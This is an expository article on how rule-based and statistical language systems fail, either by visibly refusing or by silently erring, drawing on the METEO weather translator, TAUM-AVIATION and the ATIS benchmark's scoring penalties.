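# Visible refusal and silent error in rule-based and statistical language systems

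## Two ways a language system can fail

Natural language processing is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Its programs translate, transcribe speech, answer questions, correct spelling, or analyze the grammar of sentences. Engineers have built them in two broad ways. In a rule-based system, people write dictionary entries and grammar rules, and the program applies them to each input. In a statistical system, people write a general procedure that estimates from a large collection of text or speech (a corpus) how likely a word or structure is, given the ones around it. Rule-based work dominated the field into the 1980s, and statistical methods took over most of it during the 1990s. The neural networks behind current chatbots are also statistical, since their makers fit them to text instead of writing rules.

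A hand-written grammar often returns nothing for a sentence outside its rules. A statistical system nearly always returns something, and its wrong outputs have the same form as its right ones. This contrast is usually called "graceful degradation versus silent error", but the label conflates two properties that can vary separately, namely how fast quality falls as the input gets stranger and whether the system gives any sign that it has fallen.

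### One sentence, two programs

*Robust stochastic parsing* (Ailomaa, Kadlec and colleagues, 2006) uses a toy grammar with two rules for English noun phrases. One allows an adjective followed by a noun, as in "successful brothers", and the other allows a possessive followed by a noun, as in "your brother". To apply this grammar to the sentence "Your successful brother sings", we can add a rule that a noun phrase plus a verb makes a sentence, and a dictionary that lists the four words with their categories.

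A parser is a program that tries to build a whole sentence out of such rules, and the structure it finds is a parse. On this sentence the parser can join "successful" and "brother" into a noun phrase, which leaves a possessive, a noun phrase and a verb. No rule joins a possessive to a noun phrase, and the possessive rule needs a noun next to "your", so the parser returns no analysis. It also returns no analysis if "podcaster" replaces "brother", because the dictionary has no category for "podcaster" and so no rule can use it.

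The sentence is correct English that the grammar happens not to cover. Ailomaa and colleagues call such cases extra-grammatical and distinguish them from ungrammatical input, such as slips and hesitations in speech. The program returns "no analysis" in both cases. This result reliably shows that the program has failed, but gives much less information about why.

Now give the sentence to a statistical proofreading program that must decide whether the writer meant "your" or "you're". A simple version scores each spelling by how often each word follows the one before it in the corpus. If c(v) is the number of times word v occurs and c(v, w) the number of times w comes straight after it, the estimate is

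P(w | v) = c(v, w) / c(v)

and the score of a sentence is the product of these figures along its length. Suppose the corpus never contains "successful brother". That one factor is zero, so the product is zero for both spellings, and the program has no basis for choosing.

Smoothing is the standard repair. It takes a little probability away from the word pairs that did occur and reserves it for those that did not. The simplest kind adds one to every count:

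P(w | v) = (c(v, w) + 1) / (c(v) + V)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, including one slot for "any word not on the list". Say V is 10,000. Say also that "your" occurs 2,000 times and never before "successful", while "you're" occurs 1,000 times, four of them before "successful". Then "successful" gets a probability of 1/12,000 after "your" and 5/11,000 after "you're". If the two spellings open sentences equally often, every other factor is identical, and "You're successful brother sings" scores about five and a half times higher than the correct sentence. The program changes a right word into a wrong one and moves on. "Podcaster" would not stop it either, because the word would take the slot for unlisted words. Both sentences have minute probabilities, but so do most sentences, which is why a low figure makes a poor alarm.

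Engineers have long used subtler smoothing formulas than adding one. Neural networks generally need no separate smoothing step, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities gives every possible next item a value above zero, which has the same effect on failure as smoothing.

The unsmoothed model in the example would also have stopped, much as the grammar did. The zero makes the failure visible, and a program can have zeros whether its rules came from a person or a corpus. The experiments of Ailomaa and colleagues support this, since the researchers extracted their grammars from treebanks, which are collections of sentences already marked with their correct structures, instead of writing them by hand. They split the data so that each grammar failed on about a tenth of the test sentences.

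They then tried three methods on only the sentences that had failed to parse. The first joins whatever partial analyses the parser has found, so it always returns something. The second lets the parser insert one extra element into an existing rule, which could allow it to parse "your successful brother", and returns nothing if that is not enough. The third applies the second method and uses the first only when that fails. The researchers judged each result by hand as good, acceptable or bad. The table counts good and acceptable results as "useful" and gives percentages of the sentences that the original grammar could not parse.

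| Corpus | Method | Useful | Bad | No analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (air-travel requests) | Glue fragments | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| ATIS | Stretch rules | 60 | 9 | 31 |
| ATIS | Stretch, then glue | 85 | 16 | 0 |
| Susanne (more varied text) | Glue fragments | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Susanne | Stretch rules | 57 | 33 | 10 |
| Susanne | Stretch, then glue | 63 | 37 | 0 |

On ATIS, filling in the 31% of sentences left blank added about 25 points of useful analyses and 7 points of bad ones. On Susanne, it added roughly 6 points of useful analyses and 4 of bad ones. A blank was therefore often worth filling, but the risk of a bad analysis depended on the text. The samples were small (89 sentences from ATIS, 134 judged from Susanne), and Ailomaa and colleagues call the results preliminary, partly because they had no application in which to check whether a "useful" analysis was of use.

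### Where "graceful degradation" comes from

The phrase "graceful degradation" comes from engineering. Parhami (1988), in *From Defects to Failures*, dates the term "fault-tolerant computing" to the mid-1960s, after more than a decade of work on building reliable machines. The aim was a computer that keeps working when a part breaks. The computing-dictionary entry *fail-soft* describes a system that still provides a reduced level of service after a single fault, and calls that state "graceful degradation".

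Psychologists usually credit the phrase "graceful degradation" to Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow, who in 1975 applied ideas about computers to the human mind. Smith's *Course Handout* (2003) explains that they plotted performance on a mental task against the resources a person gives it, such as effort and memory. More resources improve performance until the data become the limit, after which extra effort doesn't help. The idealised curve is less smooth than the phrase suggests. As resources decrease, performance declines gradually to a base level, then drops to nothing once resources fall below a minimum.

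Artificial intelligence researchers borrowed the term "graceful degradation" and applied it to faults in the input rather than in the machine. The glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* defines it as getting only slightly worse when something goes wrong, such as an unexpected input, and brittleness as the opposite. Language researchers mostly used the word "robustness" instead. Menzel (1995), in *Robust Processing of Natural Language*, complained that this word had no precise definition. In the ordinary sense Menzel described, a small departure from the expected input should cause little or no disturbance, and only badly distorted input should cause total failure.

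All of these definitions concern the slope. None of them requires the system to tell anyone that it is on the way down.

### Whether the system signals the failure

In engineering, Jim Gray of the computer maker Tandem argued in 1985 that a software module should be "fail-fast". *Background on “fail fast”* (2024) quotes him as saying that it should either work correctly or "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating". A grammar that returns no parse comes close to this ideal.

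*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) generalizes this distinction. A failure is signalled when a mechanism inside the system detects that the service has gone wrong and warns the user, and unsignalled otherwise. The detector can also fail, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss of service. When a fault leaves only part of the service running, the system signals a "degraded mode", so degradation in this sense is both graceful and announced. The paper uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, as the toy grammar does. A silent error in a language system is nearly the opposite, a wrong output that arrives without a warning.

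Parhami's example of a car with a weak joint in its brake pipe separates a failure from the warning of it. When the joint breaks, fluid leaks out and braking power falls, whether or not the dashboard has a warning light. Without the light, the driver learns of the problem by pressing the pedal and finding that the car slows less than it should. Parhami also held that people can usually recognise a failed computer system with little or no effort. That is fair for brakes but fits language systems badly, because a user who could tell at a glance that an answer was wrong would often not have needed to ask.

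A rule-based system detects a failure when its grammar cannot produce a complete parse. This checks whether the sentence fits the rules, but not whether the rules capture the writer's meaning. If a grammar can only attach "with the telescope" to "the man" in "She saw the man with the telescope", it will return that structure even when the woman was holding the telescope, and it will give no sign of the error. A simple statistical model can detect a failure when it assigns a sentence zero probability. Smoothing removes those zeros, which leaves the model without a detector unless engineers add another.

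Crossing the two properties gives four cases.

| | Failure signalled | Failure silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality falls abruptly** | A grammar that returns no parse for "Your successful brother sings" | A program that answers everything and turns to nonsense as soon as the topic changes |
| **Quality falls gradually** | A parser that stretches its rules and marks in its output where it did so | A smoothed statistical model whose answers get a little worse as the text gets less familiar |

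The two systems in the example differ in both respects, which is why a single phrase could seem to cover the difference between them. The other combinations are also possible. For example, the rule-stretching parser of Ailomaa and colleagues labels each stretched rule in the tree it returns, so users can see which part is doubtful.

A smoothed model fails silently by construction, because it always produces some output. Whether it also fails gradually has to be measured, since that output may not be nearly right. Whether a grammar fails abruptly depends on the unit of measurement. A single sentence either parses or doesn't, but over a thousand sentences the share that parses may fall gradually, from 95% to 80% to 60%, as the text moves away from what the grammar's writers had in mind.

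Menzel points out that readers accept a good deal of ill-formed language without noticing the errors, and that writers miss mistakes in their own text because they expect so strongly what it will say. He considered this a strength, and criticized the parsers of his day for having to detect an error before they could tolerate it. But that detection step was useful for trust, because it left a record that the input was odd.

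### Coverage, domain shift, confidence and calibration

Coverage is the share of inputs for which a system returns any output, and it means little without the accuracy of those outputs. Suppose a grammar analyzes 60 of 100 sentences and gets 54 right, while a statistical parser analyzes all 100 and gets 75 right. The parser produces 21 more correct analyses and 19 more wrong ones, so which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong analysis does.

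Domain shift is a difference between the text or speech used to train a system and the material people apply it to. For example, a parser trained on newspapers faces a domain shift when it is applied to patients' records. Avižienis and colleagues note that a system's specification should describe the environment in which it will run, and that omitting something from this description is a common fault. In a statistical system, the training corpus largely takes the place of this description, and there may be no written record of what the corpus omits.

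A confidence score is a system's estimate of how likely an output is to be right. The scores are well calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right, so that, for example, 80% of outputs given 80% confidence are correct. A well-calibrated system can abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is too low, which restores some of the visible refusal that a grammar provides. The right threshold again depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

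Calibration on average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a program handles 1,000 sentences and attaches 90% confidence to every answer.

| Text | Sentences | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 900 | 855 | 95% | 90% |
| Unlike the training data | 100 | 45 | 45% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |

In the bottom row, accuracy is 90%, and the reported confidence matches it exactly. On unfamiliar text, though, the program is wrong more often than right and still reports 90% confidence, so a rule to withhold any answer below 80% confidence would withhold nothing. If the program were moved to an office where half the sentences were unfamiliar, its accuracy would drop to 70% and its reported confidence would stay at 90%. Anyone who had checked the program only on its original mix of text would have had good reason to trust it, but that reason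 would no longer apply.

### The claim and the evidence that would bear on it

A common summary of this history is that statistical methods replaced brittle rules with dependence on a dataset. Menzel anticipated this dependence. He thought the statistical techniques that worked in speech recognition would not carry over easily to odd grammar, because they would need huge numbers of suitably odd sentences for training, which he judged technically infeasible. Corpora have since grown far beyond anything available in 1995, so that judgment now looks wrong, but statistical systems may still need the right examples.

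If the summary is correct, hand-written systems should lose coverage sharply on text unlike the material they were written for. Statistical systems should keep answering but become less accurate, and training on examples from the new domain should restore their accuracy where a better algorithm trained on the old examples does not. For trust, the important result would be confidence that falls more slowly than accuracy as the text becomes less familiar, as in the invented table above.

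Several findings would count against the claim that the move from hand-written rules to trained systems exchanged brittleness for dependence on a dataset. If trained systems lost little accuracy on new kinds of text, the dependence would be too weak to deserve the name. If their confidence fell in step with their accuracy, a threshold could turn silent errors back into refusals, and the loss of visible failure would be a choice made by the people who deploy the systems. The rules may also have depended on a dataset, which is the most awkward possibility for the claim, because people who write grammars add the rules that the sentences in front of them need. If a hand-written grammar and a trained parser lose the same amount of accuracy on the same unfamiliar text, there was no exchange, and the change lies in how easily a user can see the errors. Testing that requires running both on the same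 sentences, but published scores seldom come from the same text. A grammar from 1975 and a neural network from 2025 also differ in computing power, money and purpose, not only in method.

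## METEO: a weather translator that passed on what it could not analyse

In 1976 the TAUM group (Traduction Automatique, Université de Montréal) gave the Canadian government a program that translated weather bulletins from English into French. By 1973 the group had an experimental translator for general English, but Kittredge recalls in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* that its grammar was still incomplete and already had so many rules that no machine could load the whole program into working memory. TAUM therefore chose weather bulletins, which have a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns.

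METEO began translating bulletins from Halifax and Toronto daily in May 1977 and covered all of Canada from June 1978, according to Thouin's *The METEO System* (1982). Before that, a translator watched a teletype, picked out the English bulletins and had 30 minutes to return a typed French version of each. The stock phrases bored the translators, who made many mistakes and rarely stayed longer than six months.

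### One bulletin, step by step

Kittredge reproduces a forecast for the Yukon and northwestern British Columbia from 11 July 1980. The Klondike entry reads "RAIN OCCASIONALLY MIXED WITH SLEET TODAY CHANGING TO SNOW THIS EVENING", then "HIGHS 2 TO 4". The program uses a code at the top to identify where the bulletin comes from and what type it is. It processes only some types further, such as regional and marine forecasts. Others, such as general synopses and ice warnings, go straight to a person.

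The program then looks up each word in its dictionary and replaces it with an entry that gives its word class, such as noun or verb, and its semantic subclass, such as precipitation, time interval or geographic feature. Separate rules expand abbreviations, convert times to the 24-hour clock and deal with place names and temperatures.

Forecast sentences have no tensed verb, which is the point from which a grammar of ordinary English usually starts. TAUM wrote a grammar for this language alone. Nearly every sentence belongs to one of five types, depending on whether it concerns atmospheric conditions, wind speeds, temperatures and so on, and each type has its own list of possible head words. A sentence about atmospheric conditions must contain a word that the dictionary marks as a condition, such as "sunny", "rain" or "cloudiness", or the rules for that type don't apply. Its parts usually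 come in this order:

(condition) (modification of the condition) (place) (time)

Only the condition is compulsory. "FOG ALONG THE COAST THIS EVENING" has a condition, a place and a time, while "SUNNY WITH CLOUDY PERIODS TODAY" has a condition, a modification and a time. The rules join words into these parts, then join the parts into a structure for the whole sentence, which Kittredge calls a sentence tree. French words have already replaced the English ones by this stage. A last set of rules puts them in French order and makes the adjectives agree, producing a French forecast as telegraphic as the English one.

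### When the program could not build a tree

The program built a tree only if it found every word in the dictionary and could match every construction to a rule. Thouin adds that it rejected ambiguous constructions. If anything failed, the program sent the original English sentence to a translator's screen, with no partial translation or list of alternatives. The translator typed the French, and the program inserted it and sent the bulletin on. Kittredge credits the reliability of the output to this caution, since the program did not try to "guess" about what it didn't "understand". The refusal also alerted someone who could fix the problem before the public saw the bulletin.

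Kittredge and Thouin both put the share of sentences that METEO handled alone at about 80%, or slightly more. That figure covers only the bulletins that METEO accepted. Thouin reports that the weather translators had 18,000 words to deal with each day and submitted about 11,000 of them to METEO, so the program did about half of the work. (Kittredge gives a much larger daily load of 30,000 words, but Thouin's figure fits better with the three to three and a half million words a year that he says METEO translated.)

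Most rejections came from bad punctuation, spacing or formatting. Unknown words caused a substantial number, and unusual constructions caused the fewest. Most of the sentences that METEO passed on to a specialist were therefore not hard to translate, and a person might not even have noticed the error. These false alarms took little effort to handle, because forecast sentences are short and the specialist was already at the screen.

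The rarest cause, but the important one, was a sentence that departed from the usual style. A bulletin from Winnipeg told people to watch for updated warnings in a sentence that began "Persons in or near this area should be on the lookout". No rule fitted it because "should be" is a tensed verb. Kittredge says that TAUM could in principle have added rules for such sentences, but their wording varies so much that the program would have grown enormously, and nobody could have guaranteed the quality of the translations. Such sentences made up less than 1% of a typical text, so it made more sense to leave them to a person.

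Forecasters drop the telegraphic style when conditions are unusual or dangerous, so the sentences the grammar was most likely to fail on were also the ones where a mistranslation could hurt somebody. If TAUM had let the program skip whatever it couldn't analyse, the program might have found "severe weather conditions" and "area" and produced a tidy French forecast of severe weather in the area, without the instruction to watch for updates. A French reader would have had no reason to think anything was missing. Because the program refused the sentence instead, a translator had to be on hand and the warning arrived a little later, but it still included the instruction.

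Refusing some sentences did not prevent errors in the ones METEO translated. Translators only spot-checked those, and Thouin thought one of the most desirable improvements would be to let them reread and correct "successfully" translated sentences.

### The same method on aircraft manuals

TAUM's next system, TAUM-AVIATION, also produced a translation only when it had a complete analysis. The government's Translation Bureau wanted French maintenance manuals for a new patrol aircraft, the CP-140. According to Macklovitch's *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation* (1984), the manuals contained about 90 million words and would have taken four specialists ten years to translate. TAUM based its grammar and dictionary on a 70,000-word sample from hydraulics manuals.

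This language is much harder than the language of forecasts. Macklovitch gives the example "Remove fitting and drain plug", which could mean removing a fitting and then draining a plug, or removing both a fitting and a drain plug. To exclude the first reading, the dictionary has to record that plugs can't be drained, although tanks can. Linguists had to write such restrictions for word after word, and one faulty restriction could block a whole sentence.

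An independent evaluator tested the system in March 1980 on 14,000 words from three hydraulics manuals. Revisers scored its translations about 80% as high as human ones. Macklovitch says that it produced nothing for about a third of the sentences, titles and table entries. Kittredge says that "somewhat more than half" of the units passed through, which suggests that well over a third did not. Both seem to describe the same test, since their quality ratings and costs agree. Kittredge may have been rounding loosely, or counting only the units that came out in acceptable French. Macklovitch's figure is safer to use because it comes from an account that quotes the evaluator's report page by page.

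Macklovitch quotes the evaluator as explaining that the designers chose to leave blanks rather than risk incomprehensible text. Many of the blanks came from small dictionary errors that an operational version could have tolerated. Machine translation with revision cost 18.3 cents a word, against 14.5 cents for human translation with revision. Macklovitch attributes much of the revision cost to the units that revisers had to translate from scratch, and Kittredge notes that a reviser earned much more than a translator. Blanks were therefore more expensive in AVIATION, where a reviser had to translate a long technical sentence, than in METEO, where a translator had one more short sentence to type.

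A follow-up study ran the system on 5,800 words from the CP-140's electronics manuals. The quality was comparable and the grammar did better than before, but dictionary problems increased because TAUM had written the entries for hydraulics. The domain shift harmed the part of this hand-written system that TAUM had fitted most closely to its sample. Each new entry cost about $49, and the evaluator estimated that one person could add at most 450 a year. In September 1981 the Bureau gave up its plan to use AVIATION for the CP-140, and TAUM disbanded for lack of money.

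Macklovitch thought the remedy was to reduce the number of blanks while still showing revisers where the system had failed. He describes a proposal by his former colleague Pierre Isabelle to retry each failed unit with some of the restrictions switched off, and to flag the result for the reviser. Ailomaa and colleagues later tested much the same idea with their stretched rules. The Bureau also tried commercial rule-based systems that nearly always produced a translation, but revisers often found it easier to start again from the English.

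### A statistical METEO

In 2005 Langlais, Leplus and colleagues asked in *From the Real World to Real Words* whether a system trained on old bulletins could do METEO's job. They had no access to the program, so they used 4.3 million pairs of English and French sentences that Environment Canada had issued in 2002 and 2003. METEO had probably produced most of the French, so the statistical system learned largely from the output of hand-written rules and any corrections people had made to it.

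Forecasts are so repetitive that 87% of the sentences in a held-out sample also appeared in the training data when the researchers ignored differences in days, months and telephone numbers. The best system reused the stored translation for any sentence it had seen before. It sent the rest to a statistical engine that assembled translations from phrases, and a small neural network chose among the engine's candidates.

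In a 2005 test on 36,000 sentences from a later period, 20.8% of the translations differed from the published French. A 1985 evaluation of METEO 2 had found that revisers changed only 11% of 1,257 sentences. The two figures are hard to compare because many of the differences in the 2005 test were harmless, and the 1985 figure may include sentences that METEO had declined to translate. In an informal check, people accepted 77% of a sample of the "wrong" translations from the 2005 test. If that share held throughout, about one test sentence in twenty was badly translated.

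For sentences absent from the training data, the engine's output differed from the published French 64% of the time, even with the neural network's help. Such errors could easily pass unnoticed. For "HIGH 12 EARLY THIS MORNING", the ten closest translations in the stored bulletins included one that gave a high of minus 12 and another that forecast patches of fog, both of which read as normal French forecasts.

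The neural network estimated the probability that each candidate translation was entirely correct. The researchers could have used this confidence score to pass doubtful sentences to a person, as METEO did, but they used it only to pick the best candidate, so every sentence received a translation. The network also helped less on new sentences, where a warning would have been most useful. Langlais and colleagues suggest that it helped less there because they had trained it to recognise perfect translations, which are rare among new sentences.

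In 2005, people still translated weather alerts because METEO couldn't deal with them, just as it couldn't deal with the Winnipeg warning a quarter of a century earlier. Environment Canada gave the researchers five years of alerts to experiment with. The researchers expected the alerts to be less repetitive than forecasts but were confident that they could build a useful tool quickly.

### Who checks the translations now

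Canadian alerts do now pass through a trained system, and a person still reads the result. Environment Canada's *Request for Information regarding the provision of Artificial Intelligence Models for Translation* (2024) describes a tool trained only on earlier bulletins and alerts, whose drafts human translators vet and correct at all hours. Its examples include bulletins about Hurricane Lee in September 2023:

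| Forecaster's English | Machine draft | Translator's final French | Error in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| hurricane Lee | l'ouragan vents | l'ouragan Lee | The storm's name becomes "winds" |
| These bands (of downpours) | Ces bandes de neige | Ces bandes | Rain becomes snow |
| indirectly related to the hurricane | directement liée à l'ouragan | indirectement liés à l'ouragan | The meaning is reversed |

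The original METEO would have rejected the sentences containing these phrases because they all have tensed verbs. The newer tool translated them, and the translators caught the errors. Environment Canada also asked suppliers how they would detect unknown words and unusual phrasing, so that a person could check the suspicious texts. METEO's grammar rules had done this as a by-product.

Translators check the drafts under time pressure. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Translating Mother Nature* describes a team of nine translators, usually with one on duty, who have less than two minutes for a tornado warning. On 24 December 2022 the team handled more than 33,000 words, or about 11,000 per shift. That is about 23 words a minute for eight hours without a break, so the translator must rely on most of the draft being right.

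The government is considering whether to remove this check. In 2026 the environment department, ECCC, published *Demonstration of a Generative AI Translation Tool Specialized in Meteorological Jargon*, a notice asking suppliers about a system that would complete translations "WITHOUT human intervention". The notice, which closed on 29 May, only requests information and commits the government to nothing. The Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, reported on the request and said that translators still reviewed and edited the machine's text.

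In the United States, the National Weather Service replaced manual translation in late 2023 with software from Lilt, an AI company, according to Newsday (2025). The languages have included Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* (Yoksoulian, 2026) describes a study of how the service is building this into a comprehensive programme for forecasts and alerts. It is not clear who, if anyone, reads each translation before it goes out.

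### Whether refusal depended on a narrow language

Refusal was arguably practical for METEO only because forecasts use so few words and patterns. AVIATION supports this, since the same method on a richer language left a third of the units blank and cost more than human translators. Even another country's forecasts required a new linguistic model. In *"Specialized" Machine Translation*, Chandioux and Grimaila describe a version that their company built for the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta. American forecasts differed too much from Canadian ones for the developers to simply transfer the existing model, and they went through nine versions of the new one around the Games. The developers themselves report that 93.2% of the translations were right, and three bilingual meteorologists corrected the output. The company also had repeated safety advice translated and approved in advance, so the program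 never had to analyse it.

The repetition that Langlais and colleagues found strengthens the objection. A program that only looked up sentences it had seen before, and passed every new one to a person, would have covered roughly 87% of their sample without any grammar. By that measure, METEO's high coverage owed more to the repetition in the forecasts than to its rules. But such a program would be built entirely from a corpus and would still refuse visibly, much as an unsmoothed word-pair model does.

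The objection is strongest when applied to how often a system refuses. In a narrow language, refusals are rare enough for one translator to handle. AVIATION's blanks were just as visible as METEO's, but there were too many to pay for. Accepted sentences are also more reliable in a narrow language. Few words in a forecast have more than one likely meaning, so a sentence that fits the rules has probably been analysed correctly. That is less certain in a maintenance manual, and the evaluators found mistranslations as well as gaps in AVIATION's output.

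Somebody also has to act on a refusal. METEO could safely leave blanks because a translator was on duty to fill them. In April 2025 the US weather service stopped its automated translations when its contract with Lilt lapsed, as Eos reported in *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025). The service announced the gap and planned to restore the translations by 28 April, but experts warned that people who didn't read English could miss life-saving warnings in the meantime.

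## ATIS: how a scoring rule changed what systems refused to answer

For the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) tests, research groups built programs that answered spoken questions about flights, fares and ground transport from an airline database. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, or ARPA from 1993) funded the tests between 1990 and 1994, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scored the programs on the same questions. Through 1992, the penalty for a wrong answer was twice the penalty for no answer. In the December 1993 test the penalties were equal, and most systems almost stopped refusing to answer.

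### The task and the score

The questions came from volunteers who had a travel problem to solve. *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task* (Dahl, Bates and colleagues, 1994) reproduces a session in which the volunteer had to find the type of aircraft on a flight from Cleveland to Dallas that left before noon. The volunteer asked for all flights between the two cities, then for those that left before noon, then for the types of aircraft "used on these flights". A program needs the earlier questions to answer the second and third, so if it misunderstands the first, it may get all three wrong.

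Each group took a typed test, in which its program received a correct transcript of the question, and a spoken test, in which its own speech recogniser had to transcribe the question first. NIST's software compared the program's answer with a reference answer from the database. An answer had to contain at least a minimum set of facts and no more than a maximum set, as Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues explain in *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results*. NIST added the maximum after people at a 1991 meeting worried that some groups were padding their answers to be safe, so the organisers already suspected that groups were fitting their programs to the scoring.

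The main score was the weighted error:

weighted error = % no answer + 2 × % wrong

Hirschman, Bates and colleagues write in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding* (1993) that they counted wrong answers double because they believed a wrong answer might be worse than none, at least in some applications. A program that never answered would get an error score of 100%, and one that always answered wrongly would get 200%.

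*Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program*, by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, reports that in November 1992 the Canadian group INRS entered an incomplete speech system that rejected every utterance, and so scored exactly 100% on the spoken test. The group's typed entry answered questions and scored 101.5%, slightly worse than if it had rejected them all.

The score ignored questions that had no reference answer, most often because the database did not hold the information. In February 1992 these made up 284 of the 971 utterances, and NIST did not tell entrants which ones they were. The double penalty therefore did not apply when a program invented an answer to a question outside its domain, even though it should have refused.

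Hirschman and colleagues point out that the scoring software also counted any question from the program, such as a request for the travel date, as a wrong answer. A program that was unsure could therefore only guess or decline to answer.

### When it pays to answer

Suppose a program has an answer that is right with probability p. If it stays silent, it pays 1. If it answers, it pays nothing when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, so on average it pays 2(1 − p). Answering is cheaper when

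2(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1/2.

With a penalty of w for a wrong answer, the same steps give

w(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/w.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (no answer = 1) | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |

When w is 1, a wrong answer carries the same penalty as no answer, so answering improves a system's expected score whenever it has some chance of being right. Researchers have since made a similar argument about benchmarks that lead language models to guess.

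To use the rule, a program needs an estimate of p, and a confidence score provides one only if it is well calibrated. The ATIS groups mostly had cruder measures, so they had to find their cutoffs by trial. The rule also treats each question separately, whereas in a conversation a wrong answer can spoil later ones.

### SRI's experiment

The best record of such trials comes from SRI International, a research institute in California. Appelt and Jackson, in *SRI International Results February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test*, describe a program that looked for key nouns to decide what kind of thing the user wanted, then used hand-written patterns to fill slots in a template, without trying to parse whole sentences. "Show me the nonstop flights from Boston" would produce a template of type "flight", with "Boston" in the origin slot and 0 in the slot for stops. The program had 20 template types and 110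 slots.

The program scored its chosen template by the share of words in the sentence it accounted for, including function words and words it could safely ignore, such as "please". Suppose it had no pattern for price limits and a user asked "Show me the nonstop flights from Boston under two hundred dollars". At most eight of the eleven words would count, giving a score of about 0.73. The cutoff in the official test was 0.85, so the program would have refused. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would have listed the nonstop flights from Boston at any price.

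A second cutoff dealt with doubt that built up over a conversation. The program multiplied the scores of successive templates and stopped answering when the product fell below 0.82. Three questions with scores of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92 would all pass the first cutoff, but their product is 0.81, so the program would refuse the third. It also stopped after any question it failed to answer. In both cases, it started again only when the user asked something that clearly began a new topic. Appelt and Jackson call this a "ridiculous" way to treat a real user, but early experiments had led them to think it was the best strategy for the evaluation.

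After the test, they reran the program on the same 687 answerable questions with other settings. "Relaxed Cutoff" lowered the two cutoffs to 0.82 and 0.70, and "Low-Score Template" lowered both to 0.01. "Always Answer" kept the template cutoff but interpreted every question in the last known context, even if the program had failed on questions in between. "Usually Answer" did the same unless the question contained something like a pronoun that might refer to an unanswered question. "Maximum Recall" combined Always Answer with the cutoffs of 0.01, and "Maximum Precision" raised both cutoffs to 0.99. The table gives the typed results. The last column drops the double penalty, so it is the percentage of questions the program did not answer correctly.

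| Setting | Right | Wrong | No answer | Weighted error (%) | Unweighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Answer | 554 | 72 | 61 | 29.8 | 19.4 |
| Usually Answer | 538 | 60 | 89 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| Relaxed Cutoff | 537 | 62 | 88 | 30.9 | 21.8 |
| Official | 533 | 60 | 94 | 31.1 | 22.4 |
| Low-Score Template | 558 | 90 | 39 | 31.9 | 18.8 |
| Maximum Recall | 565 | 98 | 24 | 32.0 | 17.8 |
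| Maximum Precision | 480 | 38 | 169 | 35.7 | 30.1 |

Maximum Recall is sixth of the seven settings with the double penalty and first without it. The additional answers explain why. Compared with the official run, Always Answer gave 33 more answers, of which 21 were right and 12 wrong. That is 64% right, so under the double penalty they were worth giving. Moving from Always Answer to Maximum Recall added another 37 answers, of which 11 were right and 26 wrong. At 30% right, these cost more than silence under the old rule and less under the new one. (These are net figures, since a change of context can also alter the answer to a question that the program was already answering.)

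Most of the differences in weighted error are small, and Appelt and Jackson warn that another test set could have changed the ranking. They conclude with confidence only that Maximum Precision is unlikely to give the lowest weighted error. The top of the ranking is more reliable without the penalty, because an extra answer can then hardly ever make the score worse.

Even Maximum Precision, which accepted only templates with perfect scores, gave 38 wrong answers out of 518. On the spoken test it gave 62 wrong answers out of 485, or 13%. A misheard city name can fit the pattern as well as the right one, so a perfect score showed only that the program could account for the words it had received. METEO could make the same kind of silent error in a sentence it accepted.

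On the spoken test, Maximum Recall answered 68 more questions than Maximum Precision, but their weighted errors differed by less than one point. Appelt and Jackson welcomed this because a score that hardly depends on answering strategy is better for comparing how much of the domain each program covers. But a customer could not have told from the score which of the two very different programs they were getting.

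When SRI collected data from volunteers, it typically lowered the template cutoff from its test setting to 0.5, on the theory that even an imperfect answer would hold a user's interest better than frequent replies of "I don't understand".

### How bad a wrong answer was for users

An experiment that Hirschman and colleagues cite in a footnote gives some support to SRI's preference for answering. People using one ATIS system noticed 90% of its errors before they asked their next question, and took several turns to recover from the other 10%. These results reduced the estimated penalty for a wrong answer from that system to 1.25.

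The average of 1.25 makes sense if a noticed error wastes one turn, the same as no answer, and an unnoticed error wastes about three and a half, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 1.25. With a penalty of 1.25, a system should answer whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. On SRI's typed counts, Maximum Recall does best at penalties below about 1.4, Always Answer from there to about 2.3, Usually Answer up to about 3.6, and Maximum Precision beyond that. By this measure, the double penalty was making SRI's program too cautious for its users.

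But the estimate comes from one system and depends heavily on how easily users can spot a mistake. Hirschman and colleagues give the example of a program that mistakes "Tuesday" for "Wednesday". If the program shows the day next to the flights, the user can see the error. AT&T collected its ATIS data by telephone, with no screen, where such errors are probably harder to catch. If users had missed half of the errors instead of a tenth, at the same cost per error, the penalty would have been 2.25 and the threshold about 56%.

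The 1.25 figure also leaves out harm after the conversation ends. A volunteer with an invented travel problem loses only time, but a traveller who books the wrong flight also loses money.

### What happened when the penalty went

The ARPA programme manager reconsidered the double weight during 1993, and NIST reported only unweighted error for the December test. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues write in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* that the change appeared to have altered most developers' strategies, so that "little use was made" of the "No Answer" response.

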